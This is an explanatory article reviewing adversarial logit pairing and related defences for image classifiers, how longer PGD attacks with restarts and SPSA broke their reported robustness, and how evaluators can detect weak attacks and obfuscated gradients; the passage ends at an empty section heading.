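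PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, had held up on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its claims in early 2018, although they reduced two ImageNet defences of other kinds to 0% accuracy. They also noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult at ImageNet's scale. It was still unclear whether PGD training would work there.

### Three penalties on the logits

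Kannan and colleagues began with PGD training but used clean and adversarial images together, because this gave better results than adversarial images alone. They call this mixed-minibatch PGD. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) + L(θ, x, y) ]

where δ* is the change that the attack finds. The second term helps to preserve accuracy on clean images.

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a penalty for any difference between the logits of a clean image and those of its adversarial version. For a batch of m clean images xᵢ with adversarial versions x̃ᵢ, the loss is

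J + (λ/m) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖₂²

Here J is the adversarial training loss on the batch, f gives the logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original paper specifies an L2 loss, and *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as the squared distance used here. Setting λ to zero reduces the method to mixed-minibatch PGD.

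Suppose a three-class network outputs logits of (5, 3, 0) for a clean image and (3.5, 4, 0) for its adversarial version, and the first class is correct. The differences are 1.5, −1 and 0, so the squared distance is 2.25 + 1 + 0 = 3.25. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is about 1.63. The two cross-entropy losses are 0.13 and 0.99, so the total loss for this pair is 2.74. Training can reduce the penalty by moving either set of logits towards the other.

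Clean logit pairing does without adversarial images. It pairs each clean image with another clean image chosen at random, usually from a different class, and penalises the distance between their logits:

J_clean + (2λ/m) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₂²

The sum runs over the m/2 pairs in the batch, and J_clean is the ordinary training loss. If a photograph of a terrier has logits of (5, 3, 0) and one of a boat has (0, 4, 1), the squared distance is 25 + 1 + 1 = 27, although the network should classify the two differently. Researchers first used the method as a control experiment, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of pairing clean images with adversarial ones. They were surprised that it gave high robust accuracy on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

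They suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write this loss as

J_clean + β‖Z‖_F

where Z holds all the logits in the batch and ‖Z‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the terrier and the boat, that is √51, or about 7.1.

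Kannan and colleagues made their ImageNet claims only for adversarial logit pairing (ALP). They also tested clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which, unlike adversarial training, add almost nothing to the computation of ordinary training. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD, against 93.2% for mixed-minibatch PGD training. On SVHN, clean logit pairing reached 39.1%, against 44.4%. The best results relied on adding random noise to the training images, and on MNIST noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to about 25%.

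### Why a penalty might help

In adversarial training, a network learns to label both a photograph of a cat and its altered version "cat", but nothing in the loss connects the altered picture to the original. ALP adds that connection by comparing the network's logits for the two pictures. On ImageNet, it compares all 1,000 logits, whereas the label gives only the correct class. Kannan and colleagues hypothesised that this would push the network to rely on features that survive the attack, such as the position of the cat's ears, and to ignore the rest. They also likened ALP to distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. In ALP, the same network's outputs on clean and adversarial images would each serve as a training target for the other.

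Their own control experiment fits this explanation poorly. A terrier and a boat share no cat's ears, yet pairing unrelated images also appeared to make networks more robust. The alternative explanation, that small logits themselves help, has a problem of its own. Under a linear approximation, the smallest ℓ∞ change that lifts a wrong class i above the correct class y has size

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖₁

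as Shafahi and colleagues show. Halving every logit halves the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Smaller logits help only if the gradients shrink by a larger factor than the gap between the logits does. The same researchers found that adversarial training does shrink the gradients more on MNIST, which gave them a reason to try imitating it with a penalty. But logit squeezing did not have that effect on its own. With strong squeezing and no added noise, an MNIST network had 0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, while adding noise during training raised the figure to 76.1%.

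The pairing penalty can also fall without any gain in robustness. If the network in the ALP example halves all its logits, they become (2.5, 1.5, 0) and (1.75, 2, 0). The penalty drops from 1.63 to 0.41, and the total loss drops from 2.74 to 1.68, even though the cross-entropy terms rise slightly. Both predictions stay the same, so the network still misclassifies the adversarial image. The cross-entropy terms do limit how far training can shrink the logits.

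In other cases the penalty is stricter than it needs to be. Logits of (7, 5, 2) give exactly the same probabilities as (5, 3, 0), because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, but the squared distance between them is 12. Kannan and colleagues knew of this property and thought it might even help training. They had found that ALP did better on MNIST at several settings than virtual adversarial training, which penalises differences between the output probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that clean and adversarial images come from quite different distributions, so forcing their logits together is too demanding and lowers accuracy on clean images. They instead compare the relative sizes of the logits.

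### Six days on 53 graphics cards

For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception v3, the architecture from the 2016 paper, to make the results easier to compare. They used 53 workers, each with one Nvidia P100 graphics card. Each worker computed gradients on 32 images, and the system combined the gradients of 50 workers before each update, for an effective batch of 1,600 images. The other three workers were backups. When workers updated the network independently, some gradients were out of date by the time they arrived, and training converged poorly. Synchronised training took about six days, or 318 days of computing on a single card.

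All the adversarial images in training came from targeted attacks. The stated objective maximises the loss on the correct label, so training did not follow it exactly.

### Eight attacks of at most ten steps

The test used four attack procedures:

- **Step:** one gradient step from the clean image.
- **R+Step:** a random step followed by one gradient step, as in the test for gradient masking in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.
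- **Iter:** several gradient steps from the clean image.
- **PGD:** several gradient steps from a random starting point.

The researchers ran each procedure with random target classes and again with the least likely class as the target, for eight attacks in total. For the multi-step attacks, they varied the settings up to a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. They reported accuracy under the most damaging attack.

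The suite of eight attacks is less thorough than it sounds. Four of them compute only one gradient, so a defence can easily resist them by masking that gradient. The other four are limited to ten steps. With a step size of 2 and a budget of 16, ten steps from a random start are too few for over a third of the pixel values to reach the far end of their allowed range. The suite also has no untargeted attack.

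### The reported results

Top-5 accuracy in the table is the share of images whose correct class is among the five classes with the highest logits. The black-box attacks again use adversarial images made on another network. All the defences use Inception v3 unless the table gives another architecture.

| Defence | White-box, top 1 | White-box, top 5 | Black-box, top 1 | Black-box, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
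| None | 0.7% | 4.4% | – | – |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% | 74.3% |
| One-step adversarial training | 1.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Mixed-minibatch PGD | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 62.3% |
| ALP | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 74.0% |
| ALP, ResNet-101 | 30.2% | 55.8% | 36.0% | 62.2% |

Kannan and colleagues concluded from the white-box figures that PGD training could converge on ImageNet, though it raised accuracy only from the previous best of 1.5% to 3.9%. They also concluded that adding the pairing penalty raised accuracy by another 24 points, and they described the total gain as a twentyfold improvement on earlier defences. Accuracy on clean images was 72%, about six points below that of an ordinary Inception v3, a loss they considered small.

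On the ResNet-101, they also compared ALP with two standard training techniques that others had linked to robustness. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the wrong ones, scored 1.6% under PGD. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, scored 0.1%. Neither technique uses adversarial images, so comparing ALP with mixed-minibatch PGD is more informative.

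That baseline of 3.9% looks weak in hindsight. Later in 2018, Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 52.5% without a pairing penalty, at the same budget and against a ten-step attack towards random targets. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their network was larger, they trained it against a longer attack, and their test did not include least-likely targets. Still, the gap suggests that the baseline fell well short of what PGD training could do on ImageNet. Some of the apparent benefit of pairing may have come from comparing it with a poor version of adversarial training.

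Two of the older baselines also seem to come from a different test. The figures for no defence and for one-step adversarial training match, to the decimal, the top-1 and top-5 accuracies that Kurakin and colleagues had published for 20 steps of size 1. Their attack could move a pixel value as far as ten steps of size 2 could, but it computed the gradient twice as many times. This hardly affects the ranking, since accuracies of 0.7% and 1.5% could barely fall further. But the defence with the highest score probably faced a shorter attack than the two older networks did.

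The black-box claim was more modest. Adversarial images made on an ALP network using several steps towards random targets lowered the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. The researchers suggested that these images transferred well because the ALP network was trained on multi-step attacks, while earlier tests had used images from networks with at most one or two steps of adversarial training. The result is useful whether or not ALP is a good defence, because it exposed a weakness in the leading black-box defence of the time.

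The paper gives ALP's black-box accuracy as 46.7% in the results tables and 47.1% in the discussion. The second figure is probably a mistake, since the results table gives 47.1% for ensemble adversarial training. The difference is about 200 of the 50,000 validation images, and either figure supports the paper's claim that the two defences performed about equally. ResNet-101 scored ten points lower than Inception v3 in the black-box test despite its higher white-box score, so this result depended on the architecture.

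Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no certificate to back the figure they measured for ALP. They wrote that their defences were not yet sufficient to secure a real system and that later attacks might succeed against them. Four months later, Engstrom and colleagues successfully attacked a released ALP network.

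## Why did logit pairing fail under longer attacks?

Kannan and colleagues released their code and some trained networks in July 2018, and Engstrom and colleagues published an attack on one of those networks the same month. At a budget of 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly, compared with the 27.9% reported in the original paper. The two figures describe different networks, so a longer attack can't account for the whole gap. In October, Mosbach and colleagues ran short and long attacks on the same networks, so their results show the effect of attack length much more clearly.

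### Up to 1,000 steps

The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When Engstrom and colleagues raised this to 100, accuracy fell sharply. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. With random targets, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and had a 98.6% success rate. The untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The original claim covered only targeted attacks, so 0.6% is the fairer comparison.

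They also attacked an undefended network at budgets from 0 to 16/255. At the largest budget, both this network and the ALP network were close to 0% accurate. ALP hindered the attack only by increasing the number of steps it needed to converge.

Their summary table gives 1.5% instead of 3.9% as the claimed accuracy of PGD training on ImageNet, but this mistake doesn't affect the attack results.

### The loss surface around an image

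To find out why the attack took so long, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images. They shifted each image by varying amounts along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random vector of +1s and −1s, and computed the loss at each combination. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was unusually low and its loss surface was bumpier than the ordinary network's.

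On a bumpy loss surface, successive PGD steps can partly cancel, so the attack needs more of them. The researchers also tracked the loss at each step of attacks on a single image. Both targeted and untargeted attacks took more steps to succeed on the ALP network than on the ordinary one, and the researchers found that this was generally true for other images too.

The step-by-step curves are better evidence than the surface plots because they follow the path the attack took. The network takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, and each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images. A slice can look rough even if the attack would never pass through it, or smooth even if the attack gets stuck elsewhere.

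### Two criticisms of the training objective

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that ALP departs in two ways from robust optimisation, the approach behind Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Robust optimisation minimises the loss only on the worst allowed version of each image, whereas ALP also minimises the loss on clean images. ALP's training attack also moves each image towards a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss for the correct one. A network trained this way might learn to resist attacks that try to make it label a terrier as a boat, but still mistake one breed of terrier for another after a small change to the image.

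The released network departed further from robust optimisation than the paper's method did. Mosbach and colleagues point out that it had trained on clean examples only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended pairing together with half clean and half adversarial images. The objective that Engstrom and colleagues wrote down fits the released version:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λD(f(x), f(x + δ*)) ]

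Here D is the distance between the two sets of logits. The cross-entropy term L covers only the clean image, so only the pairing penalty connects the adversarial image to the correct label. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network robust, or by distorting the loss surface until the short training attack ends at a harmless point, much as one-step adversarial training had done in the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues. The plots and the slow convergence suggest that training reduced the penalty partly in the second way.

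### What the developers replied

According to Engstrom and colleagues, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence and said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased networks, which they were still investigating. Nobody appears to have published a test of those networks since, and Kannan and colleagues do not seem to have replied in public.

The networks differed in more than their training images. The released one was a ResNet-50 that worked on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, while the paper's results came from an Inception v3 and a ResNet-101. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from different networks. The 0.6% result shows that the released version of the defence failed. It also leaves the original 27.9% unsupported, because a test of at most ten steps was too weak to establish that figure. There is only indirect evidence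 of how far the unreleased networks' accuracy would have fallen under a longer attack.

### Short and long attacks on the same networks

Most of that evidence comes from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. Kannan and colleagues had also released an ALP network for this dataset, first trained on full ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Mosbach and colleagues attacked that network and 12 others that they trained from scratch.

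They searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for strong PGD settings, then added random restarts. Their baseline attack on Tiny ImageNet took ten steps of 2/255, as in the original paper. The strong attack took 400 steps of 4/255, and its final version used 100 restarts, or 40,000 forward and backward passes per image. Every attack had a budget of 16/255 and a random target.

The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images. "Half" and "full" refer to the share of adversarial images in the classification loss. The second column shows which attack generated the adversarial images during training, either untargeted or aimed at the least likely class.

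| Training method | Training attack | No attack | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | – | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | – | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| ALP, clean images only | untargeted | 53.3% | 17.4% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| ALP, clean images only | least likely | 53.5% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
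| Released ALP network, fine-tuned | least likely | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial | untargeted | 54.7% | 23.1% | 21.5% | 17.9% |
| Half adversarial with ALP | untargeted | 37.4% | 26.1% | 23.2% | 20.1% |
| Half adversarial | least likely | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial with ALP | least likely | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Full adversarial | untargeted | 19.6% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
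| Full adversarial | least likely | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Full adversarial with ALP | least likely | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for the fifth row, ending at 0.3% instead of 0.8%, but this doesn't change the relevant ranking.

The released ALP network had the highest accuracy of all 13 networks under the ten-step attack, but came eighth under the strongest attack, behind every network trained to classify adversarial images. It lost almost nine-tenths of its ten-step accuracy, whereas the network with full adversarial training against least-likely targets lost just over a third, falling from 25.5% to 16.3%. The released network also benefited from earlier training on full ImageNet, which probably explains much of its 72.0% accuracy on clean images.

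The drop from 31.8% to 10.0% came from both the larger number of steps and the doubled step size. Ten steps of 2 cannot move every pixel value across its allowed range from a random start, while 400 steps of 4 could cross that range 50 times.

The last column probably overstates some of the lowest accuracies. The researchers' code, *evaluating logit pairing methods* (2018), draws one random target per image and keeps it for all restarts. It appears to draw from all 200 classes, including the correct one. If so, about five images in 1,000 were attacked towards their own correct label, which would explain why the undefended network kept 0.4% accuracy. With least-likely targets, that network kept 0.0%, as did clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. The released ALP network kept 4.2% in that test, so its small remaining accuracy was probably not just a result of how the code picked targets.

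### Would the unreleased networks have done better?

The closest match in the table to the original paper's method is half adversarial training with ALP against least-likely targets. Its accuracy fell from 26.3% to 13.5%. If the unreleased ImageNet networks behaved the same way, a longer attack would have roughly halved their 27.9% accuracy rather than reducing it to 0.6%. This is only a rough guide, because ImageNet has five times as many classes as Tiny ImageNet, and the released ImageNet network did worse than its Tiny ImageNet counterpart, though the two faced different attacks.

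The same row shows that adding pairing to half-and-half PGD training raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by only 1.2 points under a ten-step attack, from 25.1% to 26.3%. In the original results, the same addition had raised accuracy on ImageNet by 24 points. This difference strengthens the suspicion that much of the ImageNet gain came from a weak baseline.

### Logit squeezing and a gradient-free attack

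The methods that avoid adversarial training did worst. Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing and measured 70.6% accuracy under the usual 40-step attack. An attack with 200 much larger steps lowered this to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%. An adversarially trained network kept 88.0% accuracy under the same attack. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 27.0% to 1.7%.

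They also tried SPSA, an attack that Uesato and colleagues had used on earlier defences. SPSA does not backpropagate. It picks a random vector v with entries of +1 and −1, measures the loss a short distance c away from the image in both directions, and estimates the gradient as

ĝ = v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / (2c)

It averages this over many random vectors and then takes a step. The method is useful when a defence has made the true gradient zero or meaningless, because the differences in loss may still show which direction to step in.

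Against logit squeezing on MNIST, one run of SPSA with 200 steps and batches of 8,192 left 54.1% of images correctly classified. An evaluator who relied on it as the final check would have reported more than ten times the accuracy that remained under the strongest PGD attack. SPSA estimates the slope differently from PGD, but it still climbs from one starting point and can stop at the same kind of poor local maximum. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SPSA had no restarts, but even a single 200-step run of PGD lowered accuracy further, to 39.0%.

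Accuracy under SPSA was 16.5 points lower than under the usual PGD attack for logit squeezing, but only 2.3 points lower for full adversarial training. An attack without access to gradients shouldn't beat one that has them by so much, so the result suggested that the usual PGD settings were poor for the logit squeezing network, though it didn't show how poor.

Attacks with many restarts took a great deal of computation. Ten thousand runs of 200 steps come to two million forward and backward passes for each small MNIST image. According to the description of *evaluating logit pairing methods*, only many steps combined with many restarts could break these models. The description invites other researchers to find attacks that need less computation.

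### Does pairing help adversarial training?

Pairing may still help when added to adversarial training. The next table compares networks with and without the penalty under the strongest PGD attack that Mosbach and colleagues ran on each dataset.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Without pairing | With pairing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | half | 88.2% | 89.9% | +1.7 |
| MNIST | full | 88.0% | 85.7% | −2.3 |
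| CIFAR-10 | half | 7.3% | 10.5% | +3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | full | 6.7% | 6.4% | −0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, untargeted training | half | 17.9% | 20.1% | +2.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, least-likely targets | half | 9.4% | 13.5% | +4.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, least-likely targets | full | 16.3% | 16.5% | +0.2 |

Pairing helped in all four comparisons where half the training images were clean, and made no clear difference or did harm where all were adversarial. This is possibly because the penalty offsets some of the weight that the classification loss puts on clean images. The pattern needs more evidence, since each figure comes from a single trained network and, with 1,000 test images per figure, only the gains of 3.2 and 4.1 points are clearly larger than the sampling error.

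The gains also came with lower accuracy on clean images, and the size of the loss varied a lot. On Tiny ImageNet, the 4.1-point gain came with a loss of 1.1 points, which looks like a good trade-off. The 2.2-point gain came with a loss of 17.3 points, from 54.7% to 37.4%. With full adversarial training, a gain of 0.2 points (two images) came with a loss of 4.2 points.

Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were true robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface. If pairing distorted the surface, restarts should hurt the paired networks more. On Tiny ImageNet, with half adversarial training against least-likely targets, 100 restarts lowered accuracy by 5.2 points with pairing and 4.1 without. With untargeted training, the drops were 3.1 points with pairing and 3.6 without. These similar drops suggest that pairing added little distortion of its own on Tiny ImageNet.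 On MNIST with full adversarial training, 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy by 8.1 points with pairing and 4.7 without, so a single run may have missed some failures because of the pairing penalty.

### Steps, surface or objective?

The robustness figures were too high because the attacks used too few steps. The attack on the released ImageNet network became much stronger at 100 steps, and the released Tiny ImageNet network lost most of its apparent robustness in a single longer run. But adding steps reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks much less. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152, which had no pairing penalty, kept 39.2% accuracy after 2,000 steps. Short tests are therefore only part of the explanation, since they overstated the robustness of some networks far more than others.

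The distorted loss surface helps to explain that difference, and the best evidence for this comes from restarting the attack from other points. On the released Tiny ImageNet network, restarts cut the remaining accuracy by 64%, from 10.0% to 3.6%. They cut it by 16% on the network with full adversarial training against least-likely targets. Restarts would have added little to a 400-step run if the only problem had been that the attack stopped too soon.

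However, a strange-looking loss surface does not prove that a defence is worthless. Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ALP on clean images only, and plots of its loss surface showed a local maximum at the original image, which can stop a gradient attack from getting started. Yet the network was still 88.9% accurate after 10,000 restarts, about as good as adversarial training. The corresponding CIFAR-10 network's surface seemed suitable for gradient attacks, and restarts lowered its accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%.

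The training objective probably explains why the networks kept so little robustness on the larger datasets once the attack worked. On Tiny ImageNet, no network trained to classify only clean images kept more than 3.6% accuracy under attack, while every network also trained to classify adversarial images kept at least 9.4%. The pairing penalty was a poor substitute for including adversarial images in the classification loss on this dataset, though it was a good one on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at least against these attacks.

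The evidence for the two specific criticisms by Engstrom and colleagues is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues consider the criticism of targeted training confirmed, and their results with half adversarial training support it. The network trained on untargeted attacks kept 17.9% accuracy under attack, against 9.4% for the one trained on least-likely targets. With full adversarial training, the untargeted network did worse, at 12.5% against 16.3%. But that untargeted network was only 19.6% accurate on clean images, so its training had largely failed and the comparison is weak evidence. Xie and colleagues also trained with targeted attacks and got a network that withstood long targeted ones, so targeted training cannot explain ALP's failure by itself.

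Replacing the clean images with adversarial ones raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3% when training used least-likely targets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Including some clean images in the loss therefore seems much less harmful than leaving out the adversarial ones.

### Later work on pairing losses

Pairing penalties are older than ALP. Mosbach and colleagues mention a similar loss term from 2017, the conditional variance penalty, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen developed for a different problem, shifts between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Researchers continued to use such penalties after 2018, but looked more closely at how they affect the logits.

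Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, argued that much of ALP's benefit comes from making the logits smaller. An attack usually lowers the correct class's logit and raises the others. ALP's penalty brings the clean and adversarial logits closer together by pushing the correct class's logit up on the adversarial image and down on the clean one. Adversarial training already pushes it up on the adversarial image, so the penalty's main new effect is to make the network less confident about clean images.

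They also wrote each logit as a shared scale γ times a remaining part. For one class, with parts ℓ for the clean image and ℓ̃ for the adversarial one, the penalty and its derivative are

P = ½(γℓ − γℓ̃)²

∂P/∂γ = γ(ℓ − ℓ̃)²

Unless the two parts are equal, a training step on this term alone moves γ towards zero. Only the cross-entropy loss counteracts this.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this argument. Pairing reduced the variance of an 18-layer network's logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing alone to ordinary adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave. Adding squeezing to ALP made the results worse at every strength they tried.

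That comparison used a ten-step attack, so we can't tell from it how much of either improvement was real. Similar caution applies to another result in the same paper, where a network trained only on clean images with label smoothing scored above 40% against ten steps of PGD. Moving 1% of the target probability to the wrong classes raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 6.1% to 38.3%. Summers and Dinneen found this hard to explain. Gradient masking seems the most likely reason, given how badly logit squeezing did under stronger attacks.

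They still defended ALP on small datasets, saying that nobody had refuted its benefits there and that their own attacks of up to 1,000 steps had not removed them. That agrees with some of the earlier MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. But when the loss surface is distorted, running an attack for more steps does not replace restarting it. On MNIST, the restarts lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 39.0% to 5.0%.

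TRADES, a widely used training method from 2019, also compares the network's outputs on clean and altered images, but it compares probabilities instead of logits. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

Here p stands for the softmax probabilities, β sets the weight of the second term, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike ALP's squared distance, it doesn't change when a constant is added to all the logits.

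As with ALP's penalty, though, halving all the logits shrinks the divergence without making the network more robust. For logits of (5, 3, 0) and (3.5, 4, 0), halving reduces the divergence from 0.55 to 0.17.

A more important difference is the attack used in training. TRADES searches for the change that makes the two outputs differ most, and training then reduces that same difference. ALP generated its adversarial images by pushing them towards a target class, then penalised a different quantity, the distance between logits. TRADES keeps the ordinary classification loss on clean images, as the released ALP network did, and has no separate classification loss on adversarial ones. Stronger attacks have since lowered TRADES's published CIFAR-10 accuracy by a few points but have not broken the defence. So a method can train on clean labels and a pairing term and still produce a robust network,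 provided the training attack searches for the worst case of that term.

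## How can an evaluator tell a weak attack from a strong defence?

A failed attack looks the same in a results table whether the classifier is robust or the search was poor. Mosbach and colleagues determined which was true of logit pairing by running long attacks with many restarts. Several tests that need less computation can expose a weak attack, though none can prove that an attack is strong enough.

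### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Training can make a network's gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples, as happened with one-step adversarial training and logit pairing. Athalye and colleagues studied defences whose design has the same effect. They called it obfuscated gradients and described three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of numerical errors or an operation such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, so a step that works for one random draw may not work for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, because backpropagation multiplies a long chain of slopes. For example, fifty stages with a slope of 0.5 each give a product of about 10⁻¹⁵.

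Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference whose papers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: three on shattered gradients, two on stochastic gradients and two on vanishing or exploding gradients. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly. The claims for the remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

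Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged but computed gradients as if each jump from 0 to 1 were a gradual ramp, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack lowered accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The defended network had been trained against a weaker attack and had not learned to resist this one.

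### Comparisons between attacks

The designers' own results already gave reason to doubt their white-box attack. It left the encoded network's accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images made on a different network lowered it to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can do anything an outsider can, so the white-box attack must have been weaker than it could have been.

Carlini and colleagues include this comparison in their 2019 checklist and recommend making it image by image, since averages can hide the cases that matter. The reverse result does not show that a defence is strong, because black-box attacks can fail against a very weak one. Uesato and colleagues tested a competition-winning denoiser for ImageNet that kept 75% accuracy on adversarial images made for the undefended network. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they attacked the denoiser and classifier together.

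An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum, or its step size is wrong. But an iterative attack can also easily beat a one-step attack on a network with masked gradients. It does so on the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step adversarial examples in 2016, although that network's gradients at the clean image were less useful than a random direction.

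Accuracy should also reach zero when the budget is large enough. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same flat grey, and the classifier must then give them all the same label. On ImageNet's validation set, that label is correct for 0.1% of images, so any higher accuracy at this budget means that the attack has failed. Accuracy that rises with the budget is another sign of failure. However, a huge budget makes the search easy, so an attack can succeed on every image at 128/255 and still miss many adversarial examples at 4/255.

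To check convergence, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images. At a budget of 8/255 and a step size of one colour level, they expect white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they mention a case that took a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a defence gets no credit for slowing the attack down. An attack that passes this check may still have converged on a poor solution, as may one with a flat loss curve. The test with restarts suggested that this had happened with the pre-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues.

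Finally, random search should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If random search did find such examples, that would suggest that the gradient attack is weak, but even poor gradient attacks usually pass this test. In a linear model with equal weights, a typical random change of ±ε to every value shifts the score by only 1/√d of the worst-case amount, or 1/388 on ImageNet. The best of 100,000 tries shifts it a little over four times as far, still only about 1% of what a gradient attack could achieve.

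Each comparison can show that an attack is inadequate, but an evaluation that passes them all does little to prove that the defence is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest known defences, does not.

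### Estimating gradients without backpropagation

Attacks that need only a model's outputs test for gradient masking more directly. SPSA, which Mosbach and colleagues ran on logit squeezing, is short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Uesato and colleagues adapted it from general optimisation to test defences. It multiplies a random vector v of +1s and −1s by the slope of the loss between x − cv and x + cv, and averages the result over many vectors. If the loss is nearly linear with gradient g, that slope equals Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ, so entry i of the estimate from one vector is

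ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼvⱼvᵢ

The terms in the sum are as likely to be positive as negative. They average out and leave gᵢ.

Suppose a defence rounds colour values to multiples of 16, so the loss is a staircase with a slope of zero on every step. But if c is two colour levels, x + cv and x − cv fall on different steps for about a quarter of the colour values, and the difference in loss shows which direction is uphill.

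SPSA needs many forward passes because its gradient estimates are noisy. If all the gradient entries have similar sizes, averaging over n random vectors leaves noise in each entry of about √(d/n) times the entry itself, where d is the number of input dimensions. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 vectors per step, which takes 16,384 forward passes and leaves noise about 4.3 times the size of each entry for a standard ImageNet input. With too few vectors, SPSA is a weak attack even against an undefended model. At a budget of 2/255, an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 kept 29% accuracy with 256 vectors per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

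With enough computation, SPSA showed that two defences were weak. Their designers had relied on transferred images or could not backpropagate through the whole system. The first defence, which compresses each image as a JPEG before classification, was the ImageNet defence whose accuracy fell from 15% to 0%. The second, PixelDefend, moves images towards the training distribution, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to 10%, though Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images.

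Evaluators should hope for results like those for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The network's gradients were evidently useful to PGD, although both attacks could still have missed the same adversarial examples.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) applies the same reasoning to training methods that give some images more weight than others. These methods mostly did not improve accuracy under SPSA, so the researchers inferred that their gains under other attacks came from obfuscated gradients. This is weaker evidence of obfuscated gradients than SPSA beating PGD on the same network and images.

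### Designing an attack for the defence

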